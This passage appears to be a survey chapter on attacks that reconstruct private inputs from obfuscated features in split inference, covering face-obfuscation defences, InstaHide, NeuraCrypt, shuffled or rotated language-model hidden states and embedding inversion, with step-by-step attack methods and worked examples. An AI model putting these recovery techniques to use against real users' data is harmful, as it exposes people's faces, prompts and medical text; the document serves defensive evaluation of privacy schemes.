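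Distillation barely improved the reconstructions at the two deepest splits, and at the first fully connected layer it made them slightly worse under adversarial training. But the ordinary attack did poorly there even without a defence, so the depth of the split probably protected the inputs more than the obfuscator did. Yang and colleagues advise designers to split the network that deep. However, their attack has no generative prior, and DRAG, which has one, succeeded even at CLIP's last layer.

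The attacker didn't need to know the exact network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, an attack on a VGG-16 network with adversarial training after its first block reached an SSIM of 0.457 without distillation. Distillation raised this to 0.678 with a VGG-16 shadow model, 0.682 with a smaller VGG-13 and 0.671 with a ResNet-18, although these shadow models had classification accuracies of only 72%, 65% and 61%.

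At the same split, strengthening the defence by raising the weight λ from 1 to 5 lowered the ordinary attack's SSIM from 0.945 to 0.309, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to 76.5%. Distillation raised the SSIM to 0.490.

The adversarial defence in these tests was Liu and colleagues' 2019 privacy adversarial network, which penalises the attacker's pixel error, so the results don't show that DeepObfuscator itself fails. Li and colleagues had already tried that penalty in place of their own and found that people could still recognise the faces.

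### Ten face-protection methods against one attack

A stronger attacker can overturn the results of many defences at once. In *GAN-Invert* (2026), Kashyap and Ali attacked ten methods that alter photographs of faces to hide people's identities while keeping the photographs useful for other tasks. The attacker knows which method a user applied but not the user's password, random numbers or strength setting. The attacker applies the same method to public photographs of other people, using their own password, and trains an inverse network on the resulting pairs of original and altered photographs.

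This network is a U-Net trained to make reconstructions that match the original's pixels, produce similar responses in a face-recognition network, keep attributes such as age and expression, and are classified as real photographs by a second network trained to tell the two apart. Training against this second network makes it a conditional GAN, a generator that starts from a given picture instead of random numbers. Kashyap and Ali trained a separate attacker for each method, which took about five hours on one graphics processor. Each reconstruction then took 17 milliseconds.

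To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each method so that classifiers for age, gender, race and emotion averaged about 89% accuracy on the protected pictures. They then used a face-recognition network to find each person among 1,000 candidates, with different photographs of the same people. The table shows how often CosFace was right, because the attack was trained with the other recogniser, ArcFace.

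| Method | How it hides the face | Protected picture (%) | After the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualMixer | Shuffles pixels | 19.2 | 94.2 |
| AVIH | Adds a perturbation that hides the picture from people | 18.5 | 94.7 |
| CLIP2Protect | Adds make-up that follows a text description | 21.1 | 79.2 |
| Diff-Privacy | Redraws the face with a diffusion model | 20.5 | 85.7 |
| AMT-GAN | Adds synthetic make-up | 24.0 | 92.0 |
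| Feature Subtraction | Keeps only what a generator fails to reproduce | 20.3 | 92.7 |
| Disentangled De-ID | Changes the identity part of the face's code | 21.8 | 78.4 |
| PRO-Face C | Blurs, pixelates or morphs the face, then restores useful features | 23.9 | 95.0 |
| RiDDLE | Scrambles the face's code with a password | 19.4 | 83.3 |
| Identity Transformers | Swaps the face under a password | 23.5 | 92.7 |

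With 5,000 candidates, recognition fell by about 13% on average, but it stayed far above the 0.02% expected from guessing.

Kashyap and Ali also retrained Fantômas, an attack from 2022, on the same data. ArcFace recognised 10.15% of its reconstructions, compared with 87.09% for the new attack. ArcFace recognised 19.5% of the protected pictures with no attack, so on average Fantômas made the faces harder to recognise. A developer who had tested only with Fantômas would have judged all ten methods safe.

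The attacker's design and the amount of training data both affected reconstruction quality. A plain convolutional network reached a PSNR of 23.1, a ResNet-style one 25.8 and the U-Net 29.1. The PSNR was 21.4 with 1,000 training photographs and levelled off at about 29 with 20,000 or more. A test with a small attacker or a small dataset can therefore badly understate the leak.

The study's theorem that any transform with limited distortion can be inverted with arbitrarily small error is too strong. Rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 never moves a pixel by more than 5, yet no network can determine which of the possible originals produced the rounded value. The experiments do not depend on the theorem. In them, the attack became unstable once the distortion of a face, measured with ArcFace, passed about 0.6, but by then accuracy on the useful tasks had dropped below 60%.

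### "False security"

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Crafter*, use the term "false security" for protection that has not been thoroughly tested against adaptive attackers. They studied three adversarially trained obfuscators and let the attacker keep training after the obfuscator was finished. They measured the attacker's success by how often a face-recognition network identified the person in the reconstructions. On LFW, a collection of photographs of faces in everyday conditions, success against DISCO, which deletes channels, rose from 0% to 47%, 60% or 63%, depending on the strength of the defence. Success against TIPRDC, which trains an encoder to hide a chosen attribute, rose by more than 15 percentage points in 70 rounds of training.

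Their own defence, Crafter, pulls the features towards a face that belongs to nobody instead of pushing them away from the private face. For each batch of photographs, the phone simulates a white-box attacker who searches a GAN for faces with matching features. It then adjusts the features until this attacker's results look like the GAN's ordinary random faces, while limiting how far the features move from their original values. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes retraining useless, because the attacker would be trying to match random faces to unrelated real people, with no pattern to learn.

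On CelebA, Crafter lowered a white-box attacker's success from 49.2% to 8.6%, while the average score on the intended tasks fell by 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DISCO and the other adversarial defence for finished classifiers looked much safer than Crafter in ordinary black-box tests, but Crafter was safer against attackers who kept training.

Crafter's adjustments are partly random, so an attacker who receives features from the same photographs several times can average out some of the randomness. When Wang and colleagues sent the same batch of 64 photographs five times, averaging raised the attacker's success from 8.6% to 20.3%. They then shuffled the photographs in each batch, so that the attacker averaged features from different people, and success fell to 0%. Crafter keeps features close to their original values, however, so an attacker might be able to work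 out which ones belong to the same photograph and average those.

The argument about retraining also has a gap, because it assumes that the adjusted features contain nothing useful beyond the face that the simulated attacker finds. The server can still read hair colour and dozens of other facial attributes from them, so some real information about the person remains, and a new kind of attacker might use more of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may defeat Crafter.

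### What defenders can reply

In split inference, an attacker can plausibly get the access these attacks need, despite the common objection that the attacks assume too much. The phone runs the obfuscator, so an attacker can install the same app, run as many images through it as they like, and record the outputs. The server can't limit these queries because they never reach it. Wang and colleagues also treat white-box access as realistic, because the service distributes the phone's layers and an outsider can get them by posing as an ordinary user.

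Whether an attacker can get enough similar images depends on what the images show. Faces are the easiest case, because an attacker can download hundreds of thousands of them. Kashyap and Ali's attacker also worked on collections of people it had never trained on, although the PSNR for AVIH fell from 29.2 on the original collection to 26.0 on LFW. An attacker who wants to rebuild a rare kind of medical scan may not find 20,000 similar ones. Yang and colleagues' attack makes a stricter assumption, that the attacker has images from the same distribution as the target's training data.

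Defenders can also object that attackers choose weak settings for the defences they attack, as Qiu and colleagues did with DISCO. A fair study tests several settings and reports the accuracy lost at each, as Yang and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (*FaceObfuscator*, 2024) retrained attackers against six earlier systems for private face recognition, then tried to log in with the reconstructed faces. On LFW, their GAN-based attack succeeded more than 97% of the time against five of the systems when it used features captured in transit. It succeeded only 54% of the time against the sixth, InstaHide, which mixes several pictures together. But InstaHide also lowered face recognition accuracy on one dataset from 97.8% to 74.6%.

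In its developers' tests, FaceObfuscator let the same attack succeed only 0.03% of the time and lowered face recognition accuracy by only about 0.3%. It keeps two of the 64 JPEG-style frequency channels. For every login, it flips the sign of each value at random and multiplies each channel by a random power of two between 2⁻⁶⁰ and 2⁶⁰. These huge changes in scale disrupt the attacker's training.

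An attacker who knows the design can undo the scaling. Suppose a channel contains (4, −2, −3, 1), and the phone multiplies it by 8 and flips two of the signs, giving (−32, −16, 24, 8). The attacker drops the signs and divides by the largest value, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25), the correct relative sizes. The server does something similar without a secret. The attacker cannot recover the random signs. Jin and colleagues found that the protection weakened in a white-box test, although it still beat the earlier systems. They also assume a trusted server and an outside attacker. The features must let that server recognise people, so FaceObfuscator can hide what a face looks like but not whose it is. An attacker who has someone's photograph could train a recogniser on protected features to look for that person.

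### What a sound test requires

A developer can't test every attacker, but five requirements would have exposed most of the failures above.

- Train a fresh attacker on the protected output. The developer should freeze the obfuscator, start the attacker from new random weights, and continue until its score on unseen people stops improving. The simulated attacker from training doesn't count, and neither does a classifier trained only on original data.
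- Try several architectures that fail in different ways. Four similar decoders can agree and still all be wrong. A good set includes a large U-Net, an attack with a generative prior and one that first cleans the features, as distillation does. The developer should report the highest score among them, because a real attacker will use whichever works best.
- Let the attacker know the defence. The attacker should be able to average repeated outputs, undo known scaling, ignore deleted channels and include the obfuscator in a search. If the defence relies on a secret, the attacker should know everything else.
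- Run the same attack with no defence. This shows whether the attack works at all and how much of the protection comes from the obfuscator. In Yang and colleagues' test at the first fully connected layer, adversarial training lowered the SSIM from 0.452 to 0.399. Reporting only the 0.399 would have credited the obfuscator with protection that came mostly from the depth of the network.
- Measure what an attacker gets from the prior alone. The developer can train the same attacker on features that belong to the wrong photographs, so that it learns what faces look like but nothing about a particular one. For an attribute, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer.

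Developers can also use the prior-only score to spot attackers that are too weak. When Jin and colleagues' attackers recovered only an average face from FaceObfuscator, their reconstructions still had a PSNR of about 9 to 13 decibels. DeepObfuscator's reconstructor scored 6.32 on different photographs. A developer who saw a result that far below the prior-only score would know to train a better attacker before drawing conclusions about privacy.

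## Do secret keys and random networks prevent inversion?

The attackers in the previous section could install the same app as their targets, run their own pictures through it and train on the results. A defender can try to stop this by giving each user a secret. For example, a phone might shuffle its features in a secret order, rotate them, run them through a network with secret random weights, or mix each picture with others. An attacker may then know the full method but cannot run it with the user's secret.

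Such a secret resembles an encryption key, but encryption can destroy every relation between inputs. A server without the key can tell smiles from frowns only if transformed smiling faces still have something in common, so a secret transform has to preserve some structure, which attackers look for.

### Solving for a secret map

Suppose that a phone has two features, multiplies them by a secret 2 by 2 matrix M and keeps using the same matrix. The attacker happens to know that the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) produced the outputs (4, 3) and (7, 4). The inputs differ by (1, 0), so M must turn (1, 0) into (7, 4) − (4, 3) = (3, 1). It must therefore turn (0, 1) into (4, 3) − (3, 1) = (1, 2). These two results are the columns of the matrix:

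$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

When the phone later sends (5, 5), the attacker solves 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 5 and gets the input (1, 2). With d features, the attacker can recover the secret matrix M from d known pairs, as long as no known input is a weighted sum of the others. If the columns of X are the known inputs and the columns of Y are their outputs, then M = YX⁻¹. Known pairs are often easy to find, because people paste public documents into chatbots and many apps put the same instructions before every prompt.

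An attacker can undo some secret transforms even without known pairs. A rotation leaves every length, distance and angle unchanged. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with the features (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 2), whose lengths are 5, 1 and 2. The phone rotates the first by 90 degrees and sends (−4, 3). The length is still 5, so the attacker can identify the word without knowing the angle. A shuffle only reorders the values, so sorting removes its effect. The number of ways to order 4,096 features has more than 13,000 digits, but all of these orders give the same sorted list.

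An attacker can also train on many keys at once, as Kashyap and Ali did when they defeated VisualMixer's pixel shuffling without knowing the user's random numbers.

### InstaHide

InstaHide, which won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, hides the pictures that train a network instead of the inputs to a finished one. A data owner releases encoded pictures, and someone else trains a classifier on them. In its strongest version, each encoding combines six pictures:

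$$e=\sigma\circ(\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\lambda_3p_1+\lambda_4p_2+\lambda_5p_3+\lambda_6p_4)$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are private pictures, the four p's are public ones, and the λ's are random weights that add up to 1. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and σ flips the sign of each mixed pixel at random. The pictures mixed with x₁, the weights and the signs are secret and change with every encoding. But training a good classifier typically takes 50 or 100 encodings of each private picture.

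Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered the private pictures in three steps:

1. Remove the signs. A mixed pixel of 0.3 comes out as 0.3 or −0.3, and its absolute value is 0.3 either way. The random signs therefore hide only whether a mixed pixel was lighter or darker than mid-grey.
2. Group the encodings. They made their own encodings and trained a network to tell whether two of them share a private picture. It was right 91% of the time. A second network, which compared an encoding with four others from one group, was right 96% of the time. They used these comparisons to build one group for each private picture and assigned every encoding to two groups.
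3. Solve for the pictures. InstaHide mixes the labels with the same weights as the pictures, so the labels reveal λ₁ and λ₂. Each encoding then gives one equation for every pixel position.

The third step is easier to follow without the public pictures and the signs. Let A, B and C be the values of one pixel in three private pictures, mixed in pairs with equal weights. If the mixtures are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, then A + B = 1.0, A + C = 0.6 and B + C = 0.8, so A = 0.4, B = 0.6 and C = 0.2. In the real problem the public pictures add noise and the signs are missing, so Carlini and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the private pictures that best fit the mixtures.

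InstaHide's designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures, which gives an attacker 50 equations for every unknown. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. They checked a sample against the originals, which they obtained separately by attacking the weak random number generator that InstaHide's code used to produce its secrets.

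Mixing in more pictures makes this attack easier, because a sum of many public pictures looks more like even noise. The designers had argued that it would make an attack exponentially harder. Releasing only one encoding of each picture prevents the grouping. Carlini and colleagues then attacked a version that mixes four pictures by training a GAN to restore the signs and subtracting the most similar public pictures one by one. They identified all three public pictures in 69% of cases, but needed the full set of public pictures to do so.

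Testing a scheme like this with a general-purpose attack can badly underestimate how much it leaks, which probably happened with the retrained GAN attack in the FaceObfuscator tests. Carlini and colleagues successfully attacked InstaHide by exploiting how it builds its encodings, and they also proved a limit on what any useful encoding can hide.

### NeuraCrypt

NeuraCrypt, from 2021, uses a secret random network instead of a mixture. A hospital, for example, cuts each X-ray into 256 patches and runs every patch through a network whose weights it drew at random. It then adds a secret list of numbers that marks the patch's position, applies one more random layer and shuffles the patches. The shuffle changes with each X-ray, but the network and position marks stay the same for the whole dataset.

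NeuraCrypt's designers also published a challenge. The attacker receives 14,643 original chest X-rays and their encodings in scrambled order, and has to match them. This corresponds to someone who already has a patient's X-ray and wants to know whether it is in the dataset. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved it as follows:

1. They generated random networks of their own and trained a model to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given plain patch. Its inputs were the averages, variances and similar statistics of the two patches. The model was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, on networks whose weights it did not have.
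2. They combined the patch scores into a score for each pair of pictures, which was more than 95% accurate. That is too weak to identify one picture among thousands. Even a test with 99% accuracy would wrongly accept about 100 of 10,000 candidates, so only a small share of the first matches were right.
3. They undid the shuffles. Because the hospital adds the same position mark to the same place in every picture, two encoded patches from the same place resemble each other. This let them line up the patches of all the pictures and then match the pictures much more accurately.
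4. They trained a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs. Each picture gives about half a million output numbers and the network has about 30 million weights, so about 60 correct pairs are enough to determine it. Wrong matches did little harm, since they don't agree on any other network.
5. They encoded every original with the copy and compared the results with the released encodings.

The attack matched every picture in the challenge in less than six hours on one machine. It also matched all 10,000 pictures in each of the attackers' own tests, including one with a 15-layer secret network. The fourth step is the two-feature calculation on a larger scale, except that the attackers began with no known pairs and had to find them. An attacker who has none of the originals can't make these matches. One who has a few dozen, perhaps from patients who posted their own scans, could skip the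 first three steps but would still have to work out how the patches line up. With the copied network, the attacker can also attack pictures that the hospital encodes later.

### Shuffled hidden states

Services that run language models have started using secret transforms again, because cryptographic methods handle matrix multiplications reasonably well but are slow at nonlinear steps. At those steps, some services give one of the computers involved the true features in shuffled order. *PermLLM* (2024) argues that this is secure because the attention scores alone have more than 2^117 possible orders, but concedes that someone with enormous computing power could try every possible input until the values match.

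The search needed very little computing power. In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues recovered prompts one token at a time, much as SIPIT does. Their *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) adapts the attack to shuffled features, mainly by sorting both the candidate's features and the observed ones before comparing them. For example, if the word "cat" gives (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and the attacker sees (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), both sort to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7).

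If the service also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with every list that remains. Only one list can match, because the first token's features depend on no other token, the second token's depend only on the first two, and so on. Different computers round numbers differently, so Thomas and colleagues accepted any candidate within a small distance, which they tuned on 50 prompts. They also used a language model to suggest likely next words, which cut the candidates per token to about 100. Recovering a 50-token prompt then took about two minutes.

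They tested 1,000 prompts on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, at six depths in each model. With both kinds of shuffle, they recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts without error. Most of the errors in a simpler version of the test involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words.

Thomas and colleagues ran the attack on shuffled features and argued from the designs of three schemes that it breaks them all. The argument is weakest for PermLLM, which reveals the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt. It is stronger for STIP and Centaur, in which a company's server runs a model with shuffled weights. Both schemes withhold the table of word embeddings from the server, but many models reuse this table as their output layer, which the server has in shuffled form. In other cases, the server can collect the embeddings from users' requests.

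STIP and Centaur also rely on a theorem that, by one statistical measure, shuffled features are less related to the input than a single random mixture of the input's values. Thomas and colleagues point out that a single mixture may still be enough to identify the input. In the earlier example with black and white pixels, one output distinguished all four pictures. Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, which splits a prompt's tokens among several servers so that each sees only some of them. This presumably protects the user only if the servers don't pool their data.

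### Rotating the model along with the data

A client can apply a richer secret if it changes the model to match. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), the client multiplies its embeddings X by a secret rotation U and sends XUᵀ. Before this, it has replaced each weight matrix W on the server with OWUᵀ, where O is another secret rotation. The server then computes

$$(XU^{\top})(OWU^{\top})^{\top}=XU^{\top}U\,W^{\top}O^{\top}=XW^{\top}O^{\top}$$

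because UᵀU cancels out. This is the correct result, rotated by O. The next layer expects that rotation, and the client undoes the last one. The nonlinear layers need special treatment. Yukhimchuk and colleagues changed the model's normalisation so that it scales all features by the same factor, and they only shuffle the features that pass through the activation functions. They call the resulting model ConjFormer.

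The server still sees every vector's length, the distances between vectors, and the scores that the attention layers use to compare tokens. With public embeddings, the lengths of the word vectors alone identified nearly every token. The client therefore also has to fine-tune the model privately so that its embeddings no longer match the public ones.

Fine-tuning also protects the rotation itself. The server has the public weights and the rotated ones, and can search for the rotation that best turns one set into the other. The best attack of this kind first multiplies two matrices from the same layer, which cancels O and leaves only U to find. It worked before fine-tuning but did little better than guessing afterwards. In the main results, the correct token was among the attacker's ten best guesses at most 1.3% of the time, compared with over 35% without the rotation. The model's perplexity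 (its error at predicting text) rose by only 0.4%. Yukhimchuk and colleagues had to fine-tune at an unusually high learning rate to move the weights far enough, so a client who fine-tunes lightly would get less protection.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, transform the whole model and replace every word in the prompt with another according to a secret table. Their system, AloePri, adds noise to the weights of the first and last layers, multiplies the weights by random matrices that cancel out between layers, and shuffles the parts of each attention layer. The client transforms the model once, which took about eight hours for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. The model then runs at almost its normal speed, about 20 milliseconds per token with or without the protection.

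Each of these measures addresses a different leak. With only noise on the embeddings, an attack on the attention scores recovered 87% of the tokens and an attack on the hidden states recovered 40%. Adding the random matrices cut recovery from the hidden states to 0.8% but left recovery from the attention scores unchanged. Shuffling the attention layers brought both to zero. The most effective attack in Lin and colleagues' main tests compares the transformed weights with the public ones to recover the word table. It recovered 4.8% of the tokens on DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.6% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but 25% on Qwen3-14B. On another model, it recovered more than 30% when they halved the noise on the embeddings. Accuracy on most benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points.

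Both systems keep the same secret for a long time, which makes them vulnerable to an attacker who knows the text of some prompts. AloePri always replaces a word with the same substitute. ConjFormer gives a model such as Llama, which handles word order inside its attention layers, the same rotated list every time a word appears. If a user pastes a public contract and the server recognises it, the server learns the code for every word in the contract and can read those words in all later prompts, without finding the rotation or the random matrices. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that reused keys and known text may allow stronger attacks than the ones they ran.

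### Mixing with fresh secrets

*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes MixGuard, which changes its main secrets with every batch. MixGuard protects split fine-tuning, in which a client trains a language model on private text while a server runs the middle layers. The client mixes the features of its private text with those of other texts, sends the mixtures to the server, and combines the results so that the other texts cancel out.

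Suppose the private text has the single feature h = 0.5 and another text has u = 0.2. The client sends 2h + 3u = 1.6 and h + 3u = 1.1, whose difference is h. If the server doubles every number, the difference becomes 3.2 − 2.2 = 1.0, which is 2h. But if the server squares every number, the difference is 2.56 − 1.21 = 1.35 instead of h² = 0.25. A language model's layers are not linear either, so the client gets only an approximation and corrects it with a small network that it trains on public text. A second secret matrix scrambles the mixtures so that the server can't simply subtract them, and the client inserts secret tokens into the text.

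Chen and colleagues tested four standard attacks on two small models and eight tasks. They measured the overlap between the recovered and original text with ROUGE-L, where 1 means identical. On a set of maths problems with Qwen3-1.7B, an attack that inverts the features scored 0.76 without protection and 0.04 with MixGuard, while the share of problems the model solved fell only from 46.9% to 45.5%. Attacks on the gradients, which also travel between client and server during training, still scored about 0.3. Without the inserted tokens, the feature attack scored 0.27, so the mixing did not provide all of the protection.

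Because the matrices are fresh for each batch, knowing a text from one batch doesn't help an attacker solve the next. But InstaHide's secrets were fresh too, so changing them often is not enough. MixGuard has a structural weakness that an attacker could try to exploit. For the client to recover the private features, they must equal a weighted sum of the messages in the batch, with the same weights for every token. An attacker therefore needs to find only one weight per message, and can test a guess by checking whether the sum looks like the features of real text. Chen and colleagues report that MixGuard also withstood adaptive attackers who knew how it works. An independent test should include a search for these weights.

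The table compares the language-model schemes.

| Scheme | What is secret | When it changes | What a known text reveals | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIP | Order of the features | Once, at set-up | Embeddings of its words, if the server lacks them | Thomas and colleagues' token-by-token matching, on features shuffled in the same way |
| ConjFormer | Rotations and fine-tuned weights | Once per client or deployment | The rotated form of each word | Matching of lengths, weights and attention scores |
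| AloePri | Word table, random matrices and noise | Once per transformed model | The substitute for each word | Weight matching, inversion of internal states, word frequencies |
| MixGuard | Mixing matrices, other texts and inserted tokens | Matrices and other texts with every batch | Little about later batches | Inversion of features and gradients, adaptive attacks |

### Cryptography and secure hardware

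Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. Its security depends on the user keeping the key secret and on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Known pairs don't help an attacker, because standard schemes add fresh randomness to each encryption, so the same number looks different every time. A large number of possible keys is necessary for security but not sufficient, as the shuffles show.

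Secure multi-party computation splits each number into shares held by different servers. A pixel of 200 might become 77 on one server and 123 on another, and neither server can learn anything about the pixel unless they combine their shares. Each server can add its shares without contacting the others, but nonlinear steps require a lot of communication.

Both methods are still far too slow for large language models. According to Lin and colleagues, BumbleBee, which combines the two, takes about eight minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than 13 hours.

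Secure hardware is much faster. The user sends encrypted data to a protected part of the server's processor, which decrypts it and runs the model where the server's owner can't see the data. Lin and colleagues cite a system called PipeLLM that lowers throughput by less than 20% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and a large amount of software, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that timing and resource use can still leak information. Many data centres also have older chips without this protection.

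Hybrid schemes save time by using cryptography for only part of the computation, and their security depends on what they reveal in the rest. Centaur splits most of the attention calculation between two parties, but it reveals shuffled features at the nonlinear steps, and an attacker can sort them.

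## How much text can be recovered from obfuscated language-model representations?

Instead of relying only on a secret key, many defences for prompts add noise to the features, mix similar words together or swap one word for another to stop an attacker from working out the original words. This is difficult with text because even an imprecise estimate can be enough to identify a word exactly.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 30,000 in the older model BERT and 128,000 in Llama 3. It starts from each token's embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each layer updates the list at every position, and the updated lists are that layer's hidden states. In split inference, a client sends hidden states to the server.

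Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with the embeddings "cat" (1.0, 0.2), "dog" (0.8, 0.6) and "tax" (−0.5, 0.9). An attacker estimates that the embedding at one position is (0.93, 0.27). This is 0.10 away from "cat", 0.35 from "dog" and 1.56 from "tax", so the attacker picks "cat", which is correct. Choosing the nearest word removes the 0.10 error, which would have remained in the image if the two numbers had been pixels. But when an estimate is nearest to the wrong word, the attacker still gets a real word, so a false reconstruction can read as smoothly as a true one.

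### Hidden states without a defence

The injectivity theorem implies that hidden states determine the prompt, and attackers can recover most of it in practice. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers two parties who might see hidden states: a server that runs the later layers, and an outside auditor who checks the states for signs of false statements or misuse.

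An obvious attack gives every position an adjustable weight for each token in the vocabulary, and changes the weights until the hidden states match the observed ones. For a prompt of 4,112 tokens on Llama 3, that means more than 500 million weights. Dong and colleagues found that this search got stuck at deeper layers and returned unreadable text. They split the problem into two phases:

1. Search for input embeddings that produce the observed hidden states. For early layers, the attack adjusts the embeddings directly, with a penalty that keeps them similar in size and spread to real ones. For deep layers, where this search becomes unstable, it adjusts only how much of each of a set of base vectors goes into each embedding, which leaves fewer numbers to find.
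2. Replace each recovered embedding with the closest one in the vocabulary.

This attack, which needs the model's weights, recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.88 out of 100. An attacker without the weights can train a network to translate hidden states into text. Dong and colleagues reached an F1 of 81.6 this way on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. They also tried rounding, dropout and two kinds of noise as defences, but none stopped the translation attack without greatly worsening the model's own output.

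Splitting the network at a later layer usually made reconstruction harder in image networks, but it helps much less in language models. One likely reason is that each transformer layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received instead of replacing it, so traces of the original token survive. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a separate attacker for each of four split points in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. On medical text, the attackers recovered 84.7% of tokens after layer 4, 80.7% after layer 8, 80.2% after layer 12 and 81.1% after layer 16. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* applies a gradient-based search to the last layer.

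### One embedding for a whole passage

Search systems often store one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each passage and compare embeddings to find related texts. An attacker who steals the database has to recover each passage's words and their order from its single embedding.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested two commercial embedding services and an older public model, GTR-base. They used vec2text, an attack from 2023, which works as follows:

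1. The attacker embeds millions of web passages with the same service and trains a network, the inverter, to write each passage from its embedding.
2. The inverter writes a first guess for a stolen embedding.
3. The attacker embeds the guess. A second network, the corrector, compares the result with the stolen embedding and rewrites the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the third step up to five times, and stops early if the guess's embedding gets no closer.

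Each kind of text had 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the percentage that the attack recovered word for word, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
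| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

A sample counts as a failure if even one token is wrong. If an instruction has about 15 tokens and errors were independent, a 47.4% rate of exact recovery would mean that about 95% of tokens were right. Many of the failed recoveries probably still revealed the topic.

The health-related instructions may have been the easiest to recover because they often follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which the attacker's networks can learn to complete. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack on shuffled embeddings, which would have shown how much the networks can guess without information about the target. Guessing alone could hardly reproduce almost half of the instructions word for word, but it may explain much of the gap between health-related and general ones. The instructions were questions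 people asked chatbots, and the attack might do better or worse on doctors' notes.

Each attack was trained only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The paper recommends controlling access to stored embeddings as carefully as the source text requires.

### DeepInvert

Obfuscated hidden states are harder to invert because the attacker doesn't know the client's secrets, such as its random numbers or the order of its vocabulary. The attacker can imitate the defence with other secrets and train a network on the results, but the network may work only on the imitation. InvBert, an attack from 2021, has this problem. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) found that InvBert's accuracy on one defence's real output fell as training on imitations continued.

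Their solution also learns from the client's obfuscated states, which the server receives anyway, although nobody has labelled them with the right tokens. The attack has four steps:

1. Make shadow data. The attacker runs ordinary text through their own copy of the defence, with their own secrets, which gives pairs of obfuscated states and correct tokens. Against ObfusLM, the defence with the most elaborate secrets, they used seven copies with different secrets, so that the network had to learn what the copies had in common.
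2. Train on the shadow data. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the target language model to name the token at each position.
3. Train on the client's states. For each obfuscated text, the attacker makes one version with 20% of the positions blanked out and another with 40%. A "teacher" network predicts the tokens from the first version, and a "student" network has to give matching predictions from the second. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, which keeps the target from jumping around.
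4. Alternate between the second and third steps. The share of training on the client's states rises from 30% to 70%.

The student's penalty in the third step is

$$L_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v\in K_i}s_i(v)\,\log\frac{s_i(v)}{t_i(v)}$$

Here n is the length of the text, s and t are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v at position i, and K is the set of 500 tokens with the highest teacher probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "audience" 0.5, "crowd" 0.3 and "viewers" 0.2, while the student, which receives fewer of the surrounding words, gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The penalty for this position is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.3) + 0, or about 0.23. The penalty is zero when the student and teacher give the same probabilities.

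This step adds no correct answers, so it depends on the teacher already being roughly right. Early in training, the right token is rarely the teacher's top guess but is usually among its top 100, so the student learns from 500 candidates instead of one. To fill the blanks, the student has to use the surrounding words in the client's encoding, and so it adapts to the client's secrets. With the blanks, the attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens that ObfusLM protected, compared with 39.3% without them.

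### Nine defences

Huang and colleagues tested nine defences, usually with the model's first three layers on the client. The table covers six of them, protecting film reviews that the model RoBERTa classifies as positive or negative. Without a defence, the model was right 95.4% of the time. A smaller ε, the privacy setting, means stronger obfuscation. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | How it hides the text | Task accuracy | Tokens recovered, best earlier attack | Tokens recovered, DeepInvert |
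|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | Shuffles the vocabulary and moves all embeddings in a way that keeps their distances | 94.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Datamix | Mixes several inputs | 90.0 | 81.9 | 93.8 |
| Santext (ε = 3) | Swaps tokens for similar ones at random | 84.6 | 76.2 | 84.4 |
| Custext (ε = 3) | Also swaps tokens for similar ones | 93.0 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
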